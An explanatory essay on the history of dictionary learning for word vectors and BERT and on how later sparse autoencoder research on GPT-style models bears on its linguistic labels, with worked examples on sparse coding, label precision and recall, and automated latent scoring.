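# Dictionary learning on word embeddings and BERT, and what sparse autoencoders made of its linguistic claims

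## Word vectors, BERT, GPT and sparse codes

Dictionary learning, which many papers call sparse coding, takes a large collection of vectors and learns a set of directions such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few of these directions. Between about 2012 and 2022, several research groups applied it to the vectors that represent words in language software. They gave many of the resulting directions, or dictionary elements, linguistic names, such as a sense of "tie", the superlative, or a run of adjectives. From late 2022, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks applied a closely related method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to models of the GPT family.

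### One vector per word form

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them. Programs such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn these lists from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near which others. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Some relations between words become regular offsets between their vectors, so the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". But a single coordinate usually means nothing to a human reader.

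Linguists distinguish a word type, a form in the vocabulary, from a token, one occurrence of that form in text. "He left by the left door" has six tokens but five types. Word2vec and GloVe give each type one vector, called a static word vector because it is the same in every sentence.

Static word embeddings give each word form one vector, however many senses it has. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) use the example of "tie", which can be an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Each sense has its own neighbours, such as "trousers" and "waistcoat" for the clothing and "goalless" and "equaliser" for the match. Arora and colleagues argue that the word's single vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. A program that looks up "tie" gets this same vector whether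 the sentence is about a wedding or a cup final.

The uses of "left" differ in grammar as well as in meaning. The word is a verb in "the mob eventually left", an adjective in "the left hand", and a political term in "the left wing of the party". A static vector may contain traces of all three uses, but a program cannot determine from the vector alone which one a given sentence contains.

### Hidden states

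The transformer, the network design behind both BERT and GPT, starts with static vectors and then adjusts them to fit the sentence. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2, for example, splits "balloons" into "ball" and "oons". It then looks up each token's vector in a table, where "left" has the same entry in every sentence, and adds information about the token's position.

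The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from other tokens. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, by way of what engineers call a skip connection. Leaving out some rescaling, a token's vector after layer $l$ is

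$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ is the contribution of the attention step and $m_l$ that of the feed-forward network. The vector $h_l$ is the token's hidden state at that layer. The common small version of BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and so does GPT-2 small. A sentence of ten tokens therefore yields 120 hidden states, not counting the input vectors.

Each layer adds to a running sum, which the SAE literature calls the residual stream, so information from layer 2 is still in the hidden state at layer 8 unless something in between cancels it. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) relied on this in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* when they learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT together.

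### BERT and GPT-style models

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained to predict masked words in a passage from the remaining words on either side. Its attention therefore runs in both directions, and a token's hidden state can depend on the whole passage.

A GPT-style model learns to predict the next token. If a hidden state could draw on later tokens, it could already contain the one being predicted, so attention lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. GPT-2 works this way, as do most models on which researchers have trained SAEs.

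The difference matters for word senses. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs separate the senses of a word, and one of its example sentences is "The space between his teeth." In BERT, the hidden state at "space" can reflect "between" and "teeth". GPT-2 has only "The" as context at that point, so the hidden state is identical to the one at "space" in "The space shuttle landed", and no dictionary can tell the two senses apart from that vector. The hidden state at "teeth" can reflect "space", but the one at "space" is not updated when later words arrive. The test pairs this sentence with one about astronauts who walked in outer space, where "astronauts" and "outer" come before "space" and so can affect its hidden state.

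In another, harder pair from Minegishi and colleagues, both sentences open with "The ball", but one ball is a dance that was emptying out and the other rolls into a corner pocket. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its hidden states at that first "ball" must be identical in the two sentences. Yet Minegishi and colleagues, who put every sentence into a fixed prompt format before reading a vector for the target word, got different results for the two balls. That is possible only if the "ball" they read comes after the words that explain it. A finding about word senses in a GPT-style model therefore depends on where in the text the experimenter takes the vector.

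The earlier words are often enough to tell how a word is being used. "Left" is almost certainly a verb after "he has" and almost certainly not one after "held by the". But BERT also sees the words that follow, and GPT-style models don't, which makes comparisons between the two periods uneven. If an SAE on a GPT-style model has no counterpart to something Yun and colleagues reported in BERT, one possible reason is the missing right-hand context, and another is a fault in the original claim.

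### Some linguistic terms

A word sense is one of the meanings that a word form can have. "Bat", for example, can mean a flying animal or the club used in cricket. Such ambiguity is common. Arora and colleagues assembled 200 ambiguous words for one test, and WordNet, an electronic dictionary, lists 704 senses for them, about three and a half each. Linguists usually reserve "polysemy" for related senses and use "homonymy" for unrelated senses that happen to share a spelling, as with "bat". The computing papers mostly use "polysemy" for both.

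A part of speech is a grammatical class such as noun, verb or adjective. For example, "light" is a noun in "turn on the light" and an adjective in "a light meal". Inflection changes a word's form to add grammatical information without making a new word, as in "strong", "stronger", "strongest" or "win", "won". Derivation makes a new word, such as "entertainer" from "entertain". A direction's weight on a particular word or token is called its activation. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found a direction in GloVe vectors with large activations on "strongest", "funniest" and "largest", and named it "superlative".

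A phrase pattern is an arrangement that many different words can fill, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". A syntactic dependency is a grammatical link between two particular words, such as the link between "left" and its subject "mob" in "the mob eventually left". Linguists call a dependency long-range when the two words are far apart, like "keys" and "are" in "the keys to the old cabinet in the hall are missing". Yun and colleagues use "long-range dependency" more loosely, for any pattern that stretches over a long piece of text, including plain repetition.

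Inflection mostly shows in the word form itself, so a static vector can encode it. A static vector can also blend several senses or parts of speech, but it doesn't indicate which one applies in a given context. Phrase patterns and dependencies hold between tokens. A method with only one fixed vector per word form can't detect an instance of either, so claims about them begin with methods that use hidden states.

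### A sparse code for "apple"

Yun and colleagues illustrate the earlier work on static vectors by writing the vector for "apple" as a weighted sum of "mobile&IT" (0.22), "fruit" (0.16), "organism" (0.11), "dessert" (0.09) and a remainder labelled "other" (0.42).

Each name in quotation marks, apart from "other", stands for a direction, which is a list of numbers the same length as the word vector. The sum of the directions, each multiplied by its weight, is close to the vector for "apple". Zhang and colleagues named the directions by looking at the words on which each has its largest activations: "ipad", "iphone" and "android" for "mobile&IT", and "pears", "oranges" and "peaches" for "fruit".

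The code is sparse because almost all directions have a weight of zero for any given word. Zhang and colleagues learned 1,000 directions for vectors of 300 numbers, and each word uses only a small number of them. Arora and colleagues allowed each word at most five directions out of about 2,000.

When there are more directions than coordinates, the same vector can be written as a weighted sum in endless ways, most of them meaningless. Sparsity narrows the choice because each word may use only a few directions from a set shared by the whole vocabulary. The reasoning is that a direction for clothing is worth including if it helps to rebuild "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". This doesn't guarantee that a direction will match a grammatical category.

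The "apple" example does not divide the word neatly into senses. The weights add up to 1, and the largest share, 0.42, belongs to the unnamed remainder. The four named parts are not four separate senses either. A dictionary would probably put the fruit, the living thing and the dessert ingredient under one or two closely related entries, and list the technology company as a separate name. The high weight on "mobile&IT" may also partly reflect the training text, since Zhang and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl. They found that the training text mattered for "king", which had a "bedding" component in those vectors, presumably from king-size beds, but not in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia alone.

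The same kind of sum can describe a hidden state, but the weights now belong to one token in one sentence. "Apple" in a recipe might have a large activation for "fruit" and none for "mobile&IT". An SAE is a small neural network that computes all of a code's activations in one pass and then rebuilds the original vector from them. Each unit of the code, together with its matching direction, is called a latent.

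### From 2012 to 2023

Work on words began in 2012, when Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell derived sparse word vectors from statistics on which words occur together. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, instead converted finished vectors, such as GloVe's, into longer ones that are more than 90% zeros. Arora and colleagues posted their paper on word senses in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2018. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used dictionary learning to visualise word vectors and suggested BERT-like models as a next step. Two of them, Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, took that step with Yun in 2021. (Olshausen had helped to develop sparse coding in the 1990s, in research on vision.) The SAE work instead grew out of the problem that single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed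 explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge found in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that a very simple autoencoder could recover such features from artificial data. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, moving to real GPT-style models from the Pythia family. They noted that their approach was similar to that of Yun and colleagues. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used an SAE on a single-layer transformer.

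Neither of the 2023 papers set out to test the earlier researchers' claims about language. Those claims may fare differently against later evidence, so a claim about a sense of "tie" may hold up better or worse than one about a run of adjectives. Later evidence may confirm a claim or narrow it to a weaker version. A claim counts as dropped if later evidence weighs against it or researchers have abandoned it, and as untested if no later evidence bears on it.

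## What a dictionary element is in each method

Every method in this history approximates a vector $x$ by the same kind of sum:

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m = Da.$$

Here $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the dictionary elements $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are their activations, most of which are zero. Each dictionary element has a direction, which is a vector with as many entries as $x$, and an activation on every word or token in the data.

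The methods differ in how they push activations to zero and in how much computation they use to choose the remaining values. These differences determine, for instance, whether two overlapping elements are both active for the same word or one suppresses the other.

### Dictionaries for static vectors

Faruqui and colleagues wanted longer, sparser word vectors to feed into other language programs. They looked for the dictionary and the codes that together minimise

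$$\sum_i \|x_i - D a_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 + \tau \|D\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for every unit of activation. An element gets a non-zero activation only if it lowers the error faster than it raises the penalty, so elements that help too little drop to exactly zero. With only these two terms, doubling the length of every direction and halving every activation would halve the penalty without changing the approximation. The third term, a ridge penalty on the dictionary, prevents this by penalizing long directions. Faruqui and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.00001, which kept the directions close to length 1.

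Ordinary gradient descent rarely makes activations exactly zero, so the method uses a variant that tracks the average gradient of each activation and sets the activation to zero whenever that average is no larger than $\lambda$.

Faruqui and colleagues chose 3,000 dictionary elements for GloVe vectors of 300 numbers, and 91% of the activations were zero. That leaves about 270 active elements per word, nearly as many as the numbers in the original vector. Another set of vectors, with only 50 numbers each, gave codes with 98% zeros, or about ten active elements out of 500. The longer codes beat the original vectors by an average of 4.2 points across the test tasks, as intended, but 270 active elements are too many to read as a list of a word's senses.

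Arora and colleagues did want something close to a list of senses, and they replaced the penalty with a hard limit. They minimised

$$\sum_i \|x_i - D a_i\|_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero activations in each } a_i ,$$

where $k = 5$, every direction has length 1, and the dictionary has about 2,000 elements, which they called discourse atoms. Their word vectors had 300 numbers and came from 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

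Arora and colleagues solved the problem with k-SVD, a standard algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and picks, for each word, a few atoms whose weighted sum is close to the word's vector. It then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. If each word could use only one atom ($k = 1$), the method would amount to ordinary clustering, which is why they describe sparse coding as clustering with overlaps.

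Arora and colleagues use five atoms for every word, even though some words have one sense and others have ten. They tried letting this number, $k$, vary, for instance with a word's frequency, but the results were no better. Their explanation is that the atoms for one word tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of its activations can add up to little more than the squared length of its vector. If too many atoms share that total, some activations become too small to tell apart from noise.

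They chose the number of atoms by running the algorithm several times from different random starting points. A large share of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another, so combining the runs and merging duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size, roughly 2,000 atoms. They then removed around 100 atoms that looked meaningless because they were either used by a very large number of words or had no words close by.

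The name "discourse atom" comes from Arora and colleagues' model of text, in which the topic under discussion at each moment is a direction that makes words with nearby vectors likely. An atom therefore primarily represents a topic. The clothing atom can also stand for one sense of "tie" because that sense turns up in talk about clothing. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that atoms are too coarse to match dictionary senses one for one, since WordNet lists far more senses than the 2,000 atoms.

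Zhang and colleagues thought a fixed $k$ unsuitable, because words may involve different numbers of elements at different strengths. They went back to the L1 penalty and added the condition that no activation may be negative. Their method alternates between two problems:

$$\min_{a_i \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i - D a_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{D} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \|x_i - D a_i\|_2^2 \;\text{ with each } \|d_j\|_2 \le 1 .$$

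The limit on length serves the same purpose as the ridge term. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 elements, or word factors, and a penalty of 0.5. Because the error is multiplied by one half, this penalty weights error against activation the same way as the penalty of 1.0 that Faruqui and colleagues used for GloVe.

A non-negative code can only add elements together, so "apple" may contain some "fruit", but no word can contain a negative amount of it. This restriction probably loses little, since Arora and colleagues allowed negative activations and still got mostly positive ones. They suggest that the topics in which a word appears explain its use better than the topics in which it doesn't.

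Zhang and colleagues also found that several word factors may have similar meanings and activate for the same words. They measured how strongly each pair of factors activates together, kept only the strongest links, and grouped the factors using spectral clustering, which finds tightly connected groups in a network. One group is for the past tense and another is for singular forms. In such cases, the unit with a clear linguistic meaning may be a group of dictionary elements, and counting single elements would overstate how many distinct categories the method found.

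### How Yun and colleagues trained their dictionary

Yun and colleagues solved the same pair of problems for BERT, with hidden states in place of word vectors. They used the small version of BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, and left its weights unchanged. All the layers share one dictionary, so a transformer factor is the same direction in every layer, and only its activation changes.

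The largest change concerned common words. In running text "the" turns up thousands of times for every "boycott", so hidden states at "the" could dominate the dictionary. Yun and colleagues wanted every word in the vocabulary to contribute equally, and they weighted the error when updating the dictionary:

$$\min_{D} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{1}{f_i}\,\|x_i - D a_i\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f_i$ is the frequency of the word at token $i$. A word that occurs a thousand times gets a thousandth of the weight at each occurrence, so its total influence equals that of a word that occurs once. (The formula in their appendix puts the weights in a position where the sizes of the matrices do not match. The version above fits their stated aim.)

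Zhang and colleagues sampled word vectors in proportion to frequency, so common words had more influence, and they suspected that this produced some of the factors they could not name. The weighting in Yun and colleagues' method instead gives a rare word's few tokens far more influence than they would have in an unweighted dictionary. This may have favoured factors devoted to a single word form, such as the one for the verb "left".

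Yun and colleagues tried penalties from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. At each training step they took 200 hidden states, computed their codes and adjusted the dictionary slightly. The 200,000 steps used 40 million hidden states, counting repeats, and took about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

Yun and colleagues state neither the size of the dictionary nor the text it came from. They say such dictionaries typically have more elements than the vectors have dimensions, which would mean more than 768. The factors they discuss in the main text are numbered as high as 322, so the dictionary has at least that many. Without the total, readers can't work out from the paper what share of the factors had a clear linguistic meaning. In the published version, they acknowledged the danger of cherry-picking. They also set up a website where readers could browse more factors.

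The text was very probably Wikipedia. The example passages contain "@-@" in place of hyphens and "<unk>" in place of rare words, both conventions of WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. After working with the code, the blogger credwood reported in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that it used every other layer, and that what the paper calls sentences were stretches of text cut to length, often starting and ending in the middle of a sentence. These cuts matter little for "left", where a few nearby words usually settle the sense. They matter more for claims about sentence patterns, because some of the patterns would have lost their beginning or end.

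### Coding one vector with three atoms

The early methods differ most from SAEs in inference, which means finding the activations for a given vector. For example, suppose the vector is $x = (1, 1)$ and the dictionary has three atoms of length 1, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.707, 0.707)$. The third atom points in the same direction as $x$. The penalty is 0.27, as in Yun and colleagues' work.

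The first two atoms together can describe $x$. Their best activations are 0.73 each, which rebuild $x$ as $(0.73, 0.73)$. Half the squared error is 0.073 and the penalty is $0.27 \times 1.46 = 0.394$, for a total of 0.467. The third atom alone gives a lower total of 0.345. Its best activation is $1.414 - 0.27 = 1.144$, which rebuilds $x$ as $(0.81, 0.81)$.

This code leaves $(0.19, 0.19)$ of $x$ missing. Adding a little of the first atom would reduce the error at a rate of only 0.19 per unit of activation but increase the penalty by 0.27 per unit. The same holds for the second atom, so the best code is $(0, 0, 1.144)$.

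The rebuilt vector falls short of $(1, 1)$ because an L1 penalty removes weak activations and also shrinks the rest. With Arora and colleagues' method and $k = 1$, the third atom would get its full coefficient of 1.414 and rebuild $x$ exactly.

The example also shows that an atom can be close to a vector and still have zero activation. The cosine similarity between $x$ and the first atom is high, at 0.707, but the atom's activation is zero because the third atom already accounts for what they have in common. Arora and colleagues interpret an atom from the words closest to it, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the words with the largest activations, so the two lists may differ when atoms overlap.

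Zhang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues computed their codes with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Without the shortcuts that make it fast, each round does this:

$$a \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; a + s\,[D^\top(x - Da) - \lambda]\bigr).$$

In each round, the algorithm computes the part of the input that the current code doesn't reconstruct, $x - Da$, and takes its dot product with each atom. It subtracts the penalty from each dot product, adds $s$ times the result to that atom's activation, and sets any negative activation to zero. With $s = 0.5$ and a start from zero, the first round gives $(0.365, 0.365, 0.572)$, so all three atoms are active. The second gives $(0.345, 0.345, 0.600)$. The first two activations keep shrinking in later rounds until only the third atom is active. Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds for each batch, although 300 were usually enough.

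### The one-pass encoder of an SAE

An SAE does without these rounds. In its usual form it computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = D a + c,$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first formula is the encoder and the second the decoder, and training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ together to reduce the squared error plus an L1 penalty. The columns of $D$ are dictionary elements in the old sense. Each latent also has a row of $W$, which determines when it switches on.

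The simplest encoder would use the atoms themselves as the rows of $W$ and the penalty as a threshold. For $x = (1, 1)$ this gives activations of 0.73, 0.73 and 1.144. Each activation would be optimal if its atom were the only one used, and the first two would also be optimal together because their atoms are at right angles. But all three are active at once, and the decoder adds them up to $(1.54, 1.54)$, which overshoots $x$ by more than half. The total loss is 0.99, almost three times that of the best code. The overshoot occurs because the encoder compares each atom with $x$ without accounting for what the other atoms contribute to the reconstruction.

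A trained encoder can avoid this by building the comparison into its weights. Suppose the data contain only $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The first latent can use $x_1 - x_2$, the second $x_2 - x_1$, and the third $1.414\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, each followed by ReLU. If no penalty shrinks the activations, each vector activates just one latent, and the decoder rebuilds it exactly. The first latent's encoder direction is now $(1, -1)$, but its decoder direction is still $(1, 0)$. Training therefore has to give the encoder negative weights for evidence that another latent should handle the input, and thresholds that suit the vectors common in the data.

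This works only for familiar vectors. Given $(2, 0)$, the same encoder switches on the third latent as well as the first and rebuilds $(3, 1)$, although the first atom alone would be enough. In general, for positive coordinates and a very small penalty, the third atom's best activation is proportional to the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum cannot compute. An SAE with a good dictionary can therefore still give a vector the wrong code. If a latent for verbs stays off at some verb, the cause may be the encoder rather than a missing direction in the dictionary.

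A common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. This is closer to Arora and colleagues' limit of five atoms. In the example, with the atoms as encoder rows and no threshold, $k = 1$ keeps only the third atom at 1.414 and rebuilds $x$ exactly. With $k = 2$ it also keeps one of the other atoms and overshoots, because selecting the largest results doesn't account for overlap between the chosen atoms.

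In return, an SAE is faster. A thousand rounds of FISTA require about two thousand multiplications by the dictionary for every vector, while an SAE's encoder needs only one matrix multiplication. This makes it practical to train SAEs on far more text and with far more elements.

### SPINE

Researchers used one-pass encoders on word vectors well before they used them on GPT-style models. In 2018 Anant Subramanian, Danish Pruthi and colleagues presented SPINE ("Sparse Interpretable Neural Embeddings"). Zhang and colleagues describe it as a k-sparse autoencoder that followed up Faruqui and colleagues' idea of turning finished word vectors into sparse ones. A basic k-sparse autoencoder passes only the $k$ most active units of its code to the decoder, as a TopK SAE does.

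SPINE takes static word vectors as input, like the early methods, but computes each word's code with a trained encoder, like the later ones, instead of searching for it. The change from iterative coding to autoencoders was therefore separate from the change from word types to tokens, which Yun and colleagues made while still using iterative coding.

### The methods side by side

The SAE example in the table comes from Bricken and colleagues. Their SAEs took as input the outputs of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward step of a one-layer transformer, rather than the hidden state that Yun and colleagues used. They trained SAEs of several sizes and focused on one with 4,096 latents.

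| Work | Data | Amount of data | Dictionary size | Inference | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Word types | One vector per word in the vocabulary | 3,000 for vectors of 300 numbers | Gradient descent with exact zeros | None (static vectors) |
| Arora and colleagues | Word types | One vector per word, for roughly 67,000 words | About 2,000 for 300 numbers | k-SVD, at most 5 atoms per word | None (static vectors) |
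| Zhang and colleagues | Word types | 20 million draws from the vocabulary | 1,000 for 300 numbers | FISTA, up to 500 rounds | None (static vectors) |
| Yun and colleagues | Tokens | 40 million draws of hidden states | Not stated, for 768 numbers | FISTA, 1,000 rounds | All of BERT in one dictionary (every other layer in the code) |
| Bricken and colleagues | Tokens | 8 billion vectors | 512 to 131,072 for 512 numbers | One pass through an encoder | The feed-forward step of a one-layer model |

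The vocabulary figure for Arora and colleagues is an estimate based on one of their tests, in which 60,000 words made up about 90% of the vocabulary. The 20 million draws in Zhang and colleagues' row repeatedly sample the same fixed vectors, so they add no new information about any word, whereas Yun and colleagues got a new hidden state from each new token.

Dictionary size affects how to interpret an element that one method finds and another lacks. A dictionary of 1,000 elements has little room for rare patterns and may merge related ones. An SAE with 131,072 latents may split what Zhang and colleagues would have called one factor into many narrower ones. For example, several latents may together cover "superlative" even if no single latent matches it.

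### Who credited whom

Arora and colleagues named Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding as an inspiration, along with the earlier discovery that word vectors can solve analogies. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they shared Arora and colleagues' view of word vectors as weighted sums, and set out to explore it through visualisation. They summarised Faruqui and colleagues' method as non-negative coding with binary activations, but that describes only the second of the two methods in the 2015 paper. The main method allows activations of any size and either sign. Yun and colleagues cited all three papers as precedents for their work on BERT.

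SAE research had a separate origin, beginning with a 2022 report from Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* repeated that report's work on small language models. It measured the stability of its dictionaries by pairing each element of one dictionary with its closest match in another and averaging the similarities. This average rose quickly as the dictionaries grew, then levelled off. Arora and colleagues had used much the same idea when they compared runs to choose a dictionary size of 2,000 atoms. The elements in the replication usually seemed interpretable from their top-activating examples, though they had not yet been compared systematically with single neurons.

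Like Cunningham and colleagues, credwood saw the link to Yun and colleagues' BERT paper. Anthropic had then published results only on toy models, and credwood called the BERT paper the most promising work in the area. Credwood adapted the paper's code to GPT-style models but lacked the computing power to train a dictionary for one, even though the original run had needed only a single graphics card.

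Bricken and colleagues used both names for their method, with "dictionary learning" in the title and "sparse autoencoder" in the line below it. In their introduction, they credited earlier work that had applied dictionary learning to neural network activations. They described the research from the Conjecture report to Cunningham and colleagues as an independent response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper.

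## What it takes to give a dictionary element a linguistic name

None of these methods attaches a name to a dictionary element. A researcher adds the label afterwards, usually from the words or passages with the largest activations. A label such as "past tense" can then mean four different things:

- The largest activations fall on past-tense verbs.
- Most of the tokens that activate the element are past-tense verbs. This share is the label's precision.
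- Most past-tense verbs activate the element. This share is the label's recall.
- The model uses the element to handle tense, so changing the activation changes what the model does with tense.

### An invented "past tense" latent

Suppose a researcher runs a GPT-style model on 100,000 tokens of news and records which tokens activate one SAE latent. The figures here are invented.

| | Past-tense verbs | Other tokens | Total |
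|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Latent inactive | 4,400 | 93,600 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The 20 largest activations all fall on past-tense verbs, such as "said", "told" and "announced", so a researcher who reads only those examples finds a 100% match. But only 600 of the element's 2,000 activations fall on past-tense verbs, a precision of 30%, and those 600 cover only 12% of the 5,000 past-tense verbs, which is the recall. The label still fits poorly when stronger activations get more weight. If activations on past-tense verbs are on average twice as large as the others, those verbs account for only 46% of the total activation.

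The other 1,400 tokens might be quotation marks, speakers' names and the word "spokesman", in which case "reported speech" would be a better label. Removing the latent might make the model less likely to open a quotation without changing the tense of the verbs it predicts. The latent still carries some information about tense, since past-tense verbs make up 5% of all tokens and 30% of those that activate it. A statistical test would therefore find a strong association with tense even though the tense label was wrong.

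For static vectors, a researcher can compute precision and recall over the vocabulary. The test of whether "the model uses it" is harder to apply, because a table of word vectors doesn't compute anything. The nearest equivalent is to add a direction to a word's vector and look up the closest word. Zhang and colleagues got "queen" by adding four times their "female" factor to "king", and "ambulance" by adding their "vehicle" factor to "hospital". The eight examples they list don't show how often the method works.

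### Word intrusion and naming by hand

Faruqui and colleagues tested whether people could see a common theme in the top words of a dimension. In their word intrusion task, a judge sees five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Four are the top-ranked words on one dimension. The fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top 10% on some other dimension. In one set, the intruder is "identity" and the other words are "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine".

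Three judges each saw 100 sets from the original dense vectors and 100 from the sparse ones. They found the intruder 57% of the time with the dense vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. Agreement between judges rose from 70% to 77%. (The paper's prose gives 57% and 71% as the agreement figures, but its results table lists them as accuracy.)

If each set counts as one observation, the gain of 14 points is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The score for the dense dimensions is more surprising. Faruqui and colleagues had called these dimensions uninterpretable, yet judges did almost three times as well on them as they would have by guessing, so a score above chance isn't enough to justify naming a dimension. The task also uses only the dimensions on which words vary most, and only four top words from each. Judges would do very well on the invented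 latent above, since anyone can spot "tomato" among "said", "told", "announced" and "added".

Zhang and colleagues looked at more words per factor, usually about 100. They scored each word by multiplying the factor's activation on it by the word's frequency, took the top words until their scores made up 20% of the total, and named the factor after what those words shared. For just under 10% of the factors, they couldn't identify a meaning. Some of these were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others grouped rare words or common words regardless of meaning.

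A list of 100 words is much better evidence than a list of four, and most of the names fit, though the list for "national" includes "muslim" and the one for "mobile&IT" includes "steve" and "cases". A bigger problem is that the words carrying the other 80% of the weighted activation weren't used in the naming, so the precision of the labels is unknown. Zhang and colleagues did plot the "female" factor on a set of male and female words, and found it was zero on the male words and high on the female ones. This is evidence about both precision and recall, but only for the words they picked. They also reported no comparison with random directions, so it's hard to judge how impressive the 90% is.

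### The interpretability illusion

Another problem with labels for hidden states is that the top-activating examples depend on which text the researcher searches. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by running BERT on four collections of text. For each neuron, they looked for a pattern in the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

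A neuron often seemed to encode a single simple concept within one collection but a different concept in another. Neuron 221 received three different labels, and neurons showed about 2.5 patterns each on average. The effect also appeared with weighted combinations of neurons, so a learned direction can show it too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. One is the geometry of BERT's vectors. If similar sentences have nearby vectors, the sentences furthest along almost any direction, even a random one, will resemble one another, which is why the study used random directions as a baseline. The other cause is that each common collection of text covers only a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows. The top ten sentences come from the part of that slice furthest along the direction, and other text may lie further still.

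Labels drawn from a single encyclopaedia, as Yun and colleagues' labels for BERT very probably were, may not hold for other kinds of text. Wikipedia has little dialogue, few questions and hardly any sentences addressed to "you". A factor that is most active on measurements with bracketed conversions in Wikipedia might, in a novel, be most active on bracketed asides, or on something unrelated to brackets. The label therefore describes only what the factor's largest activations have in common in Wikipedia. Yun and colleagues also edited some sentences to see whether activations changed, which is a stronger test than reading examples but starts from the same kind of text.

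This problem affects labels for static vectors less. The vocabulary is finite, so a researcher can check a factor's activation on every word, and no unseen word can displace the top-ranked ones. The training text still affects the labels because it shapes the vectors, as with the "bedding" component of "king".

One remedy is to search more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its top-activating examples from the Pile, a training collection made up of many smaller datasets, and each set of examples came from at least two of them. It also focused on neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur, for instance if a neuron's largest activations all fell in ordinary prose rather than code.

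### Automated scores

An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, too many to label by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used a scoring method that researchers at OpenAI had developed for single neurons:

1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and find the 20 fragments with the highest activations.
2. Show five of these to GPT-4, with the activation on each token, and ask for a description of what the latent responds to.
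3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activations on five other high-activation fragments and five random ones.
4. Use the correlation between the predicted and actual activations as the latent's score.

The score is stricter than word intrusion because a description must also predict where the latent is inactive. In the invented example, "past tense" would lose points for each "walked" in the ten fragments that doesn't activate the latent. But ten fragments hold only 640 tokens, and half of the fragments have high activations. Cunningham and colleagues got considerably lower scores when they used only random fragments, though they think small random samples underestimate the true match because most latents are rarely active. All the fragments come from one collection of web pages, so a good score doesn't rule out the interpretability illusion.

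The first five latents in their dictionary for one layer illustrate the range of scores. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a description about the number 5 scored 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. The description most concerned with grammar of the five, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is worse than making no prediction. Someone who read only GPT-4's description might well have reported a latent for verbs.

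On average, SAE latents scored higher than single neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers of a six-layer model and almost gone in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be harder to describe from the text that activates them, because their main role is to affect the output.

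### Testing whether the model uses a latent

Cunningham and colleagues used ablation to test a latent's effect on the output. They removed the latent's contribution from the hidden state and measured how the model's scores for the next token changed. One of their latents was active mostly on apostrophes, with weaker activations on other punctuation. Removing it lowered the scores of about 12,000 possible next tokens, and the largest drop was for "s".

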